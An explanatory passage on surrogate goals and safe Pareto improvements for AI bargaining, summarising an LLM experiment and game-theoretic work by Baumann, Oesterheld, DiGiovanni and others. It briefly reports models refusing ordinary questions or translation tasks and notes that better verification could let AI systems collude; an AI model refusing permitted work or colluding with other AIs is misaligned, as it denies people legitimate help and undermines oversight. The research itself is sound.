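*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, by Oesterheld and four colleagues, gives a more ordinary example. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he does. But Bob has already told the AI agent that makes his decisions to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get what she wants.

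We can use invented numbers to see who gains. Suppose leaving the market costs Bob $400 and is worth $400 to Alice, and the advertisements would do $1,000 of damage. The agent gives in 30% of the time, and when it refuses, Alice follows through half the time.

| | Chance | Alice threatens to buy advertisements | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | 30% | Bob −$400, Alice +$400 | Bob −$400, Alice +$400 |
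| Agent refuses, Alice backs down | 35% | Nobody loses anything | Nobody loses anything |
| Agent refuses, Alice follows through | 35% | Bob −$1,000, Alice −$100 | Bob $0, Alice −$100 |
| Average | | Bob −$470, Alice +$85 | Bob −$120, Alice +$85 |

Bob still loses $120 on average because his agent sometimes gives in. But he no longer loses anything when it refuses, and Alice does as well as before. This makes the surrogate goal a safe Pareto improvement. A policy of refusing every threat would hurt Alice, which gives her a reason to resist it. Bob could also pay her in advance not to threaten him, but he would first have to work out how much she could extort from him. With a surrogate goal, he doesn't need to know whether Alice is likely to threaten him or how strong her position is.

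The same approach might work for threats against the welfare of others. For example, a system that cares about sentient beings could treat a rival that wastes computing power on meaningless sums as if it had used that power to create suffering. Baumann even suggests a surrogate goal of preventing something that would actually be wonderful, so that carrying out the threat would do good, but he considers this version especially brittle.

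### What the new goal has to be like

The agent has to care about the two threats equally. If it cared less about burned money than about advertisements, Alice would go on threatening to buy advertisements. If it cared much more, she could demand more than before. But if it cares exactly equally, she has no reason to prefer either threat and might still choose the harmful one. To steer her away from it, Bob could tell his agent to give in to threats of advertisements a little less often. However, some threateners may ignore the surrogate goal, perhaps because they don't understand it, and the agent would then resist their harmful threats more than Bob would otherwise have wanted. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore left the response to ordinary threats unchanged in their experiment.

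Both threats should also be equally hard for Alice to carry out. A surrogate goal that is easier to attack makes extortion more attractive. One that is harder to attack makes threateners worse off, and Baumann warns that they might punish people for adopting it. They would aim the punishment at the original goal, since that is what the person cares about when deciding whether to adopt a surrogate.

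Legal risks also affect which goal gets threatened. Death threats are illegal, but making a platinum sphere isn't, so the sphere might attract more threats. The difficulty of carrying out a threat can change too, as it would if better mining made platinum cheap. Baumann suggests a rule that picks different surrogate goals in different circumstances, so that the surrogate is always about as easy to attack as the original goal. Using burned money as the surrogate avoids part of this problem, because burning $100 always costs $100.

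The surrogate goal also shouldn't overlap with the original one. If the woman's surrogate goal were to prevent all murders, a death threat would target both goals. Even if the goals are unrelated, a threatener who wants to raise the stakes might threaten both. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate goal that can be thwarted to any degree. If the woman minds larger spheres more, a threatener can raise the stakes by threatening to make a larger sphere.

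When no one is making a threat, the agent should ignore the new goal. Bob, for example, doesn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. One solution is to choose something that almost never happens by itself, like the sphere. Baumann thinks a goal that stays dormant until someone makes a threat would be better, but the agent would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which he thinks is quite difficult.

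### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt the goal of preventing a threatener from burning their own money. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its online directory. Every scenario has three versions:

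- An ordinary threat, such as spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant.
- A surrogate threat, in which the company says it will burn the same amount of its own money.
- A pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

A model with the surrogate goal should give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it gave in to the ordinary threat before it had the goal. It should still ignore the pointless threat.

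The researchers first had to adjust how the models ordinarily responded to threats. Some models tended never to give in, which would have made the task trivial, because a model that refuses everything already treats all threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats at the same rate as to real ones. The researchers therefore instructed the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones, and included examples of each.

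The researchers then compared four methods.

A simple prompt contains an explanation of surrogate goals, an instruction for the model to adopt this one, and some examples of surrogate threats.

**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. The researchers took responses to ordinary threats and trained GPT-3.5 to give the same responses to the matching surrogate threats. They also trained it on ordinary threats, so that its responses to them wouldn't change, and on refusals of pointless threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

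The procedure has three steps. First, a model decides whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat with the same cost to the threatener. Finally, the model decides how to respond to the rewritten text. Each step is a fresh conversation, so the last one contains neither the surrogate threat nor any mention of surrogate goals. If it included the fact that ScamCo was only going to burn money, the model might be less likely to give in.

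**Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, except that the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

### Measuring whether the responses match

The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often a model gives in. For each scenario, they squared the difference between the model's rate of giving in to ordinary threats before the change and its rate for surrogate threats afterwards. They averaged these squares over all scenarios, so a perfect match would score zero.

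Random variation makes it harder to tell whether a model responds differently to ordinary and surrogate threats. Suppose a model gives in to the ordinary threat in 8 of 20 runs (40%) and to the surrogate threat in 10 of 20 (50%). The squared difference between the rates is 0.1², or 0.01. But two sets of 20 runs would often differ by that much even if the true rates were the same. If both true rates were 50%, the average squared difference would be 0.025.

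The researchers therefore subtracted an estimate of the part due to chance. If *x* and *y* are the two observed rates and *n* is the number of runs, the corrected score for one scenario is

(*x* − *y*)² − *x*(1 − *x*)/(*n* − 1) − *y*(1 − *y*)/(*n* − 1).

For 40% and 50%, this is 0.01 − 0.0126 − 0.0132, or about −0.016. The estimate can be negative even though a true squared difference can't, and the errors tend to cancel out over many scenarios. A true average of 0.001 would mean a typical change of about three percentage points.

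### Results

The three-step procedure did best overall. Fine-tuning matched the responses to surrogate threats slightly better, but it had larger side effects.

| Method | Response to surrogate threats | Response to ordinary threats | Response to pointless threats | Change when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor match | Changed noticeably | Varied between models | Just over 5% with reasoning, over 10% without |
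| Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5 only) | Best match | No detectable change | Generally good | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | No detectable change | Good | At most about 1–5%, depending on the model |

The last column comes from a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which banknotes might burn but nobody is making a threat. The fire would be an accident in 950 scenarios, and in the other 266 someone plans to burn the money, often as performance art. The model chooses between preventing the burning and doing something else. Preventing it is sometimes sensible, so the researchers measured only how much the surrogate goal changed the model's choice. They considered a change of more than 10% unacceptable for most purposes.

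The simple prompt also had the worst side effects on other tasks. It made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some standard ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4's test scores didn't drop, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about its goals and personality. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on ability test scores.

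Somewhat unexpectedly, GPT-3.5 learned the surrogate goal better from its own responses to ordinary threats than from those of GPT-4, a more capable model. These responses never mentioned burned money or surrogate goals, so the training paired a threat to burn money with reasoning about other harms, such as rumours. This still worked surprisingly well, perhaps because the two kinds of threat are so similar.

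### How much the experiment tells us

The experiment shows that developers can make a language model treat two kinds of threat almost alike without changing much else, but not that threateners would switch to the harmless kind. Every threat was a fixed text, so no opponent could inspect the agent, choose a target or adapt. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas in a real dispute Bob might respond to a threat of hostile advertisements by preparing his own campaign. It isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later experiments could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

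The paper appeared in April 2026, but the models it covers date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models might follow the simple prompt better, or they might be more likely to point out that burned money hurts nobody. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, so comparing fine-tuning with the three-step procedure doesn't show which would work better on a stronger model.

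The three-step procedure also works only if the first two steps succeed. If the model fails to recognise a surrogate threat, it will respond as it would to any pointless threat, and the threatener may go back to harmful ones. The researchers wrote the scenarios in this experiment to have obvious ordinary equivalents. A real threatener might announce that it will burn $1 million unless it gets its way, without mentioning what it would have done otherwise.

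### What if the threatener knows something the target doesn't?

The target can only guess how much downside each threat would have for the threatener. Alice may know that the advertisements would barely affect her reputation, or that burning money would upset her investors. If the harmful threat has less downside for her, she will use it, even if Bob expected the opposite.

Bob can make the surrogate goal easier to attack, so that Alice prefers it despite what she knows. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) uses a simple model to show that this weakens his bargaining position. Let *T* be the target's loss from an executed threat, *C* the threatener's cost of carrying it out, and α a number from 0 to 1 for how credible the threat is. If the two sides settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the target pays α(*T* − *C*)/2. For a fully credible threat that would cost Bob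 $1,000 and Alice $100, the payment is $450. If the surrogate threat costs Alice only $60, Bob's agent pays $470, because the payment rises by half of what Alice saves.

In Baumann's example, the cost of each threat follows a bell curve, and only the threatener knows the actual costs. The target chooses how much lower the surrogate threat's average cost is. The table applies his formulas to a few of these choices, assuming full credibility. All values are in standard deviations of the cost of one threat.

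| How much cheaper the surrogate threat is on average | Threats that move to the surrogate goal | Average increase in what the target pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

The benefit is *T* times the chance that the threatener follows through, times the share of threats that move to the surrogate goal. Suppose threateners follow through one time in a hundred. If an executed threat would do the target 1,000 units of harm, the choice in the third row prevents 9.2 units of harm on average and loses the target about 1. If the threat would do only 50 units of harm, the same choice prevents less than half a unit and isn't worth making. So surrogate goals make most sense against the threats that worry people focused on suffering, because carrying out one of those threats would be far worse than any concession the target might make.

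The threatener can also be unsure how much the target cares about the surrogate goal. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener who badly wants to avoid threatening a target that turns out not to care, and who gains little if the target cares far more than necessary. Such a threatener may prefer to threaten an original goal such as survival, which everyone knows people care about, even if the surrogate looks more vulnerable on average.

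How much more vulnerable the surrogate goal has to look than the original depends on how uncertain the threatener is. Suppose the threatener knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly, but its estimate of the surrogate's could easily be off by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. In one version of Baumann's model, the surrogate then has to look about 2.7 times as vulnerable on average before the threatener will choose it. If the estimate could easily be off by a factor of 7.4, the surrogate has to look about 55 times as vulnerable. A target that made itself so easy to threaten would give up a lot of bargaining power. Under other assumptions the problem disappears, since a threatener who likes to gamble may be drawn to the uncertain goal. Baumann doesn't claim to know which assumptions fit real threats.

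### Would anyone believe in the new goal?

Someone who says she dreads platinum spheres will sound as if she is bluffing. We usually judge what people care about by what they do, and a well-designed surrogate goal doesn't change what an agent does until someone threatens that goal. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that the agent could prove its sincerity by spending some resources on the goal, but one of the requirements was to avoid spending resources this way.

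The woman should also announce the new goal before she adopts it. Once she dreads the sphere, she has a reason to hide it, because telling people invites threats. If nobody believes her, threateners will keep threatening her life. Baumann thinks she would then be no worse off than if she had never adopted the goal, since she still wants to live and would respond to those threats as before.

AI systems may be able to solve this problem once outsiders can inspect or accurately simulate them. The three-step procedure might be easier to check than a fine-tuned model, since its instructions are in plain English and an outsider could try it on sample threats. But Bob could still switch the procedure off once Alice has agreed to burn money instead of buying advertisements.

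Threateners often don't study the individual target. In a fight, people punch each other in the face because nobody likes it, and an opponent won't consider your claim that you would find a light tap on the chest even worse. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* concludes that in such cases a large part of the population would have to adopt the same surrogate goal, which could be very hard to organise. A punch can also knock someone out, and a tap on the chest is difficult to give the same effect on the rest of the fight. Similarly, a military threat between AI systems might matter partly because carrying it out would destroy the target's ability to resist, which burning an equivalent amount of money wouldn't do.

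### Several targets and further changes of goal

Surrogate goals are harder to design when several people care about the same thing. The woman's family also want her to live, so a death threat puts pressure on all of them. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threatener who wants to pressure the whole family at once may go back to threatening her life. If people who only partly share a concern all adopt the same surrogate goal, some of them may lose resources to threats that would previously have targeted someone else.

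Baumann suggests that agents with similar goals should adopt similar surrogate goals, and agents with different goals should adopt different ones. But he doesn't see how separate agents would agree on this, and some might do better by deviating. An unusual surrogate goal could attract fewer threats, while a popular one could have enough powerful defenders to get threats against it banned. Oesterheld and colleagues raise the related problem that an ordinary threat against one party may draw in a third party, who would have no reason to get involved if the threatener only burned money.

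Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to change its goals again. The woman now really cares about the sphere, so she has the same reason to protect that goal with another surrogate as she had to protect her life. She might also want to remove the goal so that nobody could use it against her. Baumann replies that she could care about keeping her new goals as they are, though he admits it isn't clear how best to build this into an agent. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals, because it would take threats about platinum spheres seriously if doing so were part of the best policy for staying alive.

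### Would people start to bargain harder?

A surrogate goal works only if the agent keeps treating threats as seriously as it did when they were dangerous. But the agent's principal knows that the threats are now harmless, and so has a reason to make the agent less willing to give in to them.

A critic has formalised this worry with a story about bandits who rob a merchant's caravans. Against real guns, a caravan gets a payoff of 3 if it gives in and −2 if it resists, so it gives in. The merchant then commits his caravans to treating toy guns like real ones, and the bandits switch to toys. Against toy guns, a caravan gets 4 if it gives in and 9 if it resists, because the bandits can't hurt it. If more than half of the bandits carry toys, the merchant does better by telling his caravans to resist everyone, which still keeps his promise to treat all guns alike. Bandits who foresee this will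 keep their real guns.

Nobody has to plan this. If some merchants happen to send tougher caravans, they will make more money once toy guns are common, and others will copy them or go out of business. Firms that regularly replace their AI negotiators could gradually end up with tougher ones in the same way.

The merchant could remove the problem with a stronger promise, committing his caravans to resist no more often than they would have if the bandits had only real guns. But it is hard to know how often that would have been if nobody had ever thought of using toys. The fine-tuning experiment suggests a partial answer, since developers can record how a model responds to ordinary threats and then train it to respond to surrogate threats in the same way. That settles how one model responds, but the principal could still choose a more resistant model next year.

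Oesterheld accepts that the promise has to be of the stronger kind, and that someone who plans to adopt a surrogate goal in 20 years might make many decisions differently in the meantime. But he thinks the condition is often realistic. An agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goals. Two people who send lawyers to a single negotiation could sign a contract that pays each lawyer as if the harmless threats were real. Even if a client begged his lawyer never to give in, she would lose money by listening to him. Oesterheld admits that the client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer from the start, though it may be hard to tell in advance who is aggressive.

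The objection seems strongest for companies that deal with each other for years and keep choosing new AI systems. It is much weaker for a single system that adopts a surrogate goal early and makes all its own decisions afterwards.

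## Can AI systems make conflict less harmful without agreeing on fair terms?

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change that leaves nobody worse off, no matter how they would have bargained. Other SPIs don't require giving an AI system a new goal. For example, two systems could make the same demands they would have made anyway, but bind themselves to use a lottery instead of going to war if those demands clash.

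DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define the idea formally. Let *p* stand for the strategies the agents would have used, *f*(*p*) for their strategies after the change, and *U*<sub>i</sub> for the payoff of agent *i*. The change *f* is an SPI if, for every *p* under consideration,

*U*<sub>i</sub>(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*<sub>i</sub>(*p*) for every agent *i*,

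and at least one agent does strictly better for at least one *p*.

The improvement is safe because it holds for every *p*. Most deals help both parties only if they are right about what would have happened otherwise. An even split looks good to a party that expected 40% and bad to one that expected 60%. An SPI has to help, or at least not hurt, in both cases, so the parties can accept it while still disagreeing about who would have won.

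SPIs also differ in this way from bargaining solutions such as Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, which each pick out one deal as fair. In the earlier example, two AI systems with different ideas of fairness insisted on 45 and 60 of the 90 computers. An SPI wouldn't settle which was right. Both would go on insisting, but the resulting fight would do less damage. DiGiovanni considers SPIs unusually robust because the best-known ones leave demands unchanged. Lowering a system's demands lets rivals exploit it, and raising them makes clashes more likely.

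Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the formal concept in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). In their setting, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe it, the players send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each player tells its representative to pursue the player's true payoffs. The players can instead jointly give the representatives different payoffs and fewer options, chosen so that the representatives face the same strategic problem as before but every result is better for the players.

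Each side has to know, however, that the other's representative really cares about its new payoffs. That might be possible with a transparent AI system, but not with a human negotiator. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore looked for SPIs that rely only on promises an observer can check afterwards from the players' actions. Courts could enforce such promises without anyone having to inspect the representatives' motives or code.

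### A token game for Chicken

One method is the token game. Each player privately writes an action on a piece of paper, and then they all turn the papers over. The papers matter only because the players have committed in advance to do particular things in the real game depending on what the papers show.

In their later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply this to the game of Chicken. Their version gives Player 2 a third option, Concede. If the players were states, conceding might mean giving up a territory that the other side can use better.

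| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves | Player 2 Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 would never choose to Concede, because Swerving gives Player 2 a higher payoff whatever Player 1 does (1 instead of 0 if Player 1 Dares, 3 instead of 0 if Player 1 Swerves). In game theory terms, Swerve strictly dominates Concede. But Conceding produces a combined payoff of 8, and every other outcome produces at most 6. The players can use the extra 2 to improve the other outcomes.

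The token game replaces each payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5, which moves every payoff halfway towards 5.

| Papers show | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both Swerve |
| Only Player 1 Dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 Concedes, Player 1 pays 3 |
| Only Player 2 Dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 Concedes, Player 1 pays 5 |
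| Both Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 Concedes, Player 1 pays 4 |

Two players who each expect to get 5 will turn down a coin toss worth 3, but they have no such reason to refuse the token game, because a player who is right to expect 5 still gets 5. If both are wrong, they each lose 2 instead of 9.

The argument needs two assumptions about the players. The first is that options a rational player would never use, like Concede, don't affect how they play the rest of the game. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs. This is reasonable for ideal agents, since multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by the same positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which gambles it prefers. Today's language models might not behave like that. GPT-5.2 escalated far more in Payne's scenarios with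 deadlines than in those without, and a model could easily treat a loss of 2 as less serious than a loss of 9.

The players would still sometimes crash on purpose, because they have to end up with −2 after both papers show Dare. Otherwise, the token game would no longer be a scaled copy of Chicken. They could also reach −2 by both Swerving and then each destroying 5 units of their own wealth. The players would be equally happy with either method, but anyone who might be hurt in the crash would much prefer the second.

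Token games can work without payments. In the 2025 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld imagine two countries disputing a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each can claim all of it or only the unclaimed middle, and can send its navy or just make an announcement. Claiming only the middle is better whatever the other country does, so both do that by default. If only one then sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both claimed the whole passage and only one sent its navy, the payoffs would be 8 and −1. The countries can promise that if one wins the token game, they will draw lots for who gets 8 and who gets −1, with odds of two to one in the winner's favour. The winner still expects 5, and the loser now expects 2 instead of 0.

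### Why demands have to stay the same

A simpler plan would be to make crashes less harmful and change nothing else. Sauerberg and Oesterheld don't make this comparison, but we can work out what would happen in the mixed equilibrium from their payoffs.

Suppose a crash costs each player 2 instead of 9, and let *q* be the chance that the other player Dares. Daring is now worth −2*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 7*q*. Swerving is still worth 3 − 2*q*. These are equal when *q* is 2/5, so each player Dares 40% of the time, and they crash in 16% of games.

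| | Payoff from a clash | Chance that each player Dares | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chicken | −9 | 1/6 | 2.8% | 2.7 |
| Only the clash is milder | −2 | 2/5 | 16% | 2.2 |
| Token game | −2 | 1/6 | 2.8% | 3.8 |

Making clashes milder leaves both players worse off because they take more risks. Clashes become almost six times as common, so bystanders benefit only if the harm each clash does to them also falls to less than about a sixth of what it was.

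The token game avoids this because it improves the payoff for backing down as well as the payoff for crashing. In the original game, a player who Swerves instead of Daring saves 10 if the other Dares and gives up 2 if the other Swerves. In the token game these amounts are 5 and 1, so the ratio is the same. If only the crash gets milder, the amounts are 3 and 2, and backing down looks much less attractive.

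The mixed equilibrium is only one way to play Chicken. If both players already know who will give way, they never crash in any of the three versions. But the calculation shows why people who want to make conflict less harmful need to consider more than how bad a conflict would be once it started.

### Destroying wealth, making payments and selling bets

A token game can't improve on an efficient outcome, which is one where no feasible alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. If rational players might reach an efficient outcome by themselves, an SPI has to leave its payoffs unchanged. This greatly limits how the other payoffs can change, because each player's new payoffs have to be a linear function of their old ones. If two different payoffs for a player have to stay the same, all of that player's payoffs do.

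Sauerberg and Oesterheld study three additional kinds of promise. The first is a promise to destroy some of one's own wealth, which can help the other player. In one of their games, one outcome gives 4 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2, and any way of giving Player 1 more also gives Player 2 more. Player 2's payoffs have to stay fixed for the reason just described, so Player 2 has to promise to destroy its gain. In two-player games where ordinary token games offer no SPI, promises of this kind can benefit only one of the players.

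Payments help more. Suppose Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for Daring alone in Chicken, and nobody has the option to Concede. That outcome, with payoffs of 6 and 1, has a larger total than any other. Payments can then move each of Player 1's payoffs a fifth of the way towards 6 without changing Player 2's. After a clash, for instance, Player 1 gets −6 instead of −9. But if Player 1 gets only 5 for Daring alone, three of the four outcomes tie for the largest total, and payments can't produce an SPI.

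Even then, the players can sell a bet to an outsider. They create a contract that pays its holder 24 if both papers show Dare, and nothing otherwise. If both papers do show Dare, the players choose one of the outcomes worth 6 in total instead of crashing, and pay the holder 24. They then adjust the payments between them so that each ends up with −9, as in a real crash, which leaves their incentives unchanged. An outsider who expects both papers to show Dare one time in 36 would pay up to 2/3 for the contract, and the players can split this money.

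This is the reverse of insurance, since the players receive a fixed sum now and pay the buyer if they clash. The buyer profits from a clash, so the arrangement works only if the buyer can't provoke one. The players also mustn't commit to anything else before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. And learning what the buyer paid mustn't change their expectations of each other. They could ensure this by keeping the price secret until afterwards.

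All the payment schemes assume that the players can transfer value without losses or limits. Two companies might come close to that, but two AI systems fighting for control of a country probably couldn't, because the loser might have nothing left to pay with and there might be nobody to make the winner pay.

To find out how often SPIs exist, the researchers generated 50,000 two-player games for each number of options per player from three to nine, with random payoffs between 0 and 1. In this table, "new payoffs" refers to the method of Oesterheld and Conitzer.

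| Method | Games with an SPI | Only one player can gain | Both players can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 7.5% |
| New payoffs for representatives | 6.4% | 0% | 6.4% |
| New payoffs, with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with destruction of wealth | 10.6% | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 13.3% |

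Token games with payments look by far the best, but in most games where they work, only one player can gain. The other player has no reason to object or to take part, and might ask for something in return. Random games are also a poor guide to dangerous conflicts, which usually have one outcome much worse than all the others. The results do suggest that SPIs are far from universal if the players can't pay each other.

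### Which improvement?

If several SPIs exist, the players may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the SPI selection problem, and it could bring back the disagreement that SPIs are supposed to avoid. For example, two countries might both prefer a lottery to a war over territory, but the stronger one wants odds that reflect its strength and the weaker one wants even odds.

The random games give a rough idea of how often players prefer different SPIs. Token games with payments offer the most improvements, but they also lead to the most disagreement. Among the games where both players could gain from a token game with payments, their favourite SPIs differed about 63% of the time, compared with about 3% for new payoffs without payments.

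Disagreement over which lottery to use should matter less when a war would be catastrophic. If the war would kill everyone, both lotteries are so much better than fighting that neither country should risk much to get the one it prefers. But the same reasoning applies to the original dispute over territory, and people do risk wars over territory.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues try to solve part of this problem for program games. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for two people. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, there is no meeting and both people get 0.

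Two people may fail to arrange a meeting even if their programs can read each other. Suppose each person expects the other to submit a program that proposes its owner's favourite slot but yields to any program that never yields. Each person's best response is to submit a program that accepts only their own favourite slot. If both reason this way, one program accepts only slot 1 and the other only slot 2, so they don't meet.

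A renegotiation program adds a second stage. It contains an ordinary program, called the default, and works as follows:

1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out. If not, follow the default.

In the meeting example, both programs could still insist on slots 1 and 2, and then fall back to slot 3.

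The same approach would help the two agents whose clashing demands over a successor's values would have set off a doomsday device. DiGiovanni suggests that each agent keep its full demand but propose that, if the demands clash, they struggle for control without the device. The agents don't need to agree on how to share the successor's values.

AI systems could go further and agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a possible precedent, along with counting coup, a practice among some Native American peoples in which warriors won honour by touching an enemy. The loser of a simulated war still has an army, so each side needs a reason to trust that the other will accept the result. A detailed simulation might also include soldiers who can suffer, which is a reason to prefer a simple calculation or a lottery.

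DiGiovanni and colleagues show that adding this second stage can't hurt a selfish player if nobody punishes a program just for being willing to renegotiate. If the other side isn't willing, or proposes something different, both programs do what they would have done anyway. If the proposals match, both players do at least as well as they would have without renegotiating. But when each program proposes only one improvement, the proposals could easily fail to match.

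### A guarantee against the worst clashes

DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution is for each program to name a whole set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. The players don't have to bargain over this rule, because anyone who would prefer another rule can get the same results by changing which outcomes they accept. But they do need to use the same rule, just as they need to write their programs in compatible languages.

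Each player still has to decide how generous a set of outcomes to offer. If a player would accept outcomes that are very good for the other side, the other side has a reason to refuse everything else. The researchers therefore have each player add only outcomes that leave the other no better off than the least it could get from any efficient outcome or what it would have got anyway, whichever is better. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so the least that either person could get is 1. The first person's program adds outcomes that give the second person exactly 1 and the first at least 1. The second person's program does the reverse. The two sets of added outcomes overlap at slot 3.

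A program should also add these fallback outcomes only when the result would otherwise be worse, so it has to check what the other program accepts. If it always accepted slot 3, the shared rule might choose slot 3 even when the other side would have agreed to slot 1.

By the main theorem, under certain assumptions, players always have programs of this kind that they like at least as much as any others. These programs guarantee each player at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is called the Pareto meet minimum. In effect, nobody ends up worse off than if they had completely given in. In Chicken, each player gets at least 1 instead of −9.

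This guarantee could rule out some executed threats. When Alice threatened to spend $100 on advertisements that would cost Bob $1,000, giving in would have cost him $400. If that is the most she could extract, Bob's worst efficient outcome is losing $400 and Alice's is gaining nothing. If she carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses $1,000. Both do worse than in their worst efficient outcomes, so the guarantee excludes this result. Similarly, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that two nuclear powers would avoid mutual annihilation if both would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

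The guarantee doesn't help in less destructive conflicts. In Fearon's example, a fight over $100 costs each side $20 and is worth $30 to each on average. Each side is guaranteed only what it would get in its worst efficient outcome, which here is nothing, because the other side takes the whole $100. Both already do better than that by fighting. If fighting cost $60 each, it would be worth −$10 to each side, and the guarantee would apply. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the guarantee can't be made stronger without further assumptions, because a player who is confident that the other will accept a bad deal may have no reason to offer a better fallback.

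### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem holds even if the players are wrong about each other, which is a considerable strength, and it also covers more than two players. But it depends on several demanding assumptions.

**Independent commitments.** Each player submits its program without first seeing the others'. Macé and colleagues also assume that each player either doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about what the others will choose or ignores such evidence when deciding. In a commitment race, by contrast, players try to commit early so that others will see the commitment and adapt to it. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core of the argument holds without this assumption, but says it needs more careful checking.

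Everyone must also be able to verify everyone else's program and know all the payoffs. It isn't enough to know what a program will do, because each player needs to know what it would have done if it had faced a different program. Otherwise, a player can't tell whether its willingness to renegotiate has made the other side greedier. Nobody can do this reliably with a large neural network. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid the problem if a developer hands all the bargaining over to an AI system with such a goal, since others would then only have to verify the change of goal. (Better ways of verifying AI systems could also make it easier for the systems to collude.)

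**Nobody expects punishment.** Each player must be certain that the others won't bargain harder against it because it offers a fallback. The argument is that a player who did so would lose the fallback and therefore gain nothing. But a player might check only whether its opponent uses safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and bargain harder against those who do. It might have good reason not to look more closely, since opponents can exploit a player through the details it responds to.

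The published program also has a flaw. It offers the fallback to anyone who renegotiates in the required way, even an opponent who has become more aggressive because the fallback leaves them little to lose. DiGiovanni, who credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing this, thinks the program should offer the fallback only if the other side has not become more aggressive. This looks straightforward, but as of April 2026 he had not yet confirmed formally that it works.

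The theorem also shows only that players like these programs at least as much as the alternatives. If a player is indifferent, the researchers assume it chooses to accept more outcomes. That seems a reasonable way to break a tie, but a little extra effort to write or check the more complicated program could lead the player to choose a simpler one instead.

### Raising demands in advance

An SPI can leave a given demand unchanged and still give people a reason to start with a higher one. Suppose both players in Chicken know that a clash will lead to a fallback worth 1 to each. Swerving against a player who Dares is also worth 1, so Daring is never worse than Swerving, and it is better by 2 when the other player Swerves. If both players always Dare as a result, they get 1 each, even though the SPI's guarantee has held. Without the SPI, they would have averaged 2.7 each in the original mixed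 equilibrium.

Extortion has the same problem. If Alice knows that a refusal will cost her nothing instead of $100, she can threaten as many people as she likes.

A cautious agent will therefore take part in an SPI only if it believes that this won't make the other side greedier. DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways of spelling out this condition:

- **Participation independence:** an agent's demands are the same as they would have been if the other side had not taken part.
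- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent's demands are the same as they would have been if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

An agent can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose it expects its rivals to use SPIs and so decides to demand 60% of a resource from everyone. It demands 60% even if a particular rival refuses to take part, so it satisfies participation independence. But if it had known that this rival would refuse, it would have demanded only 50%.

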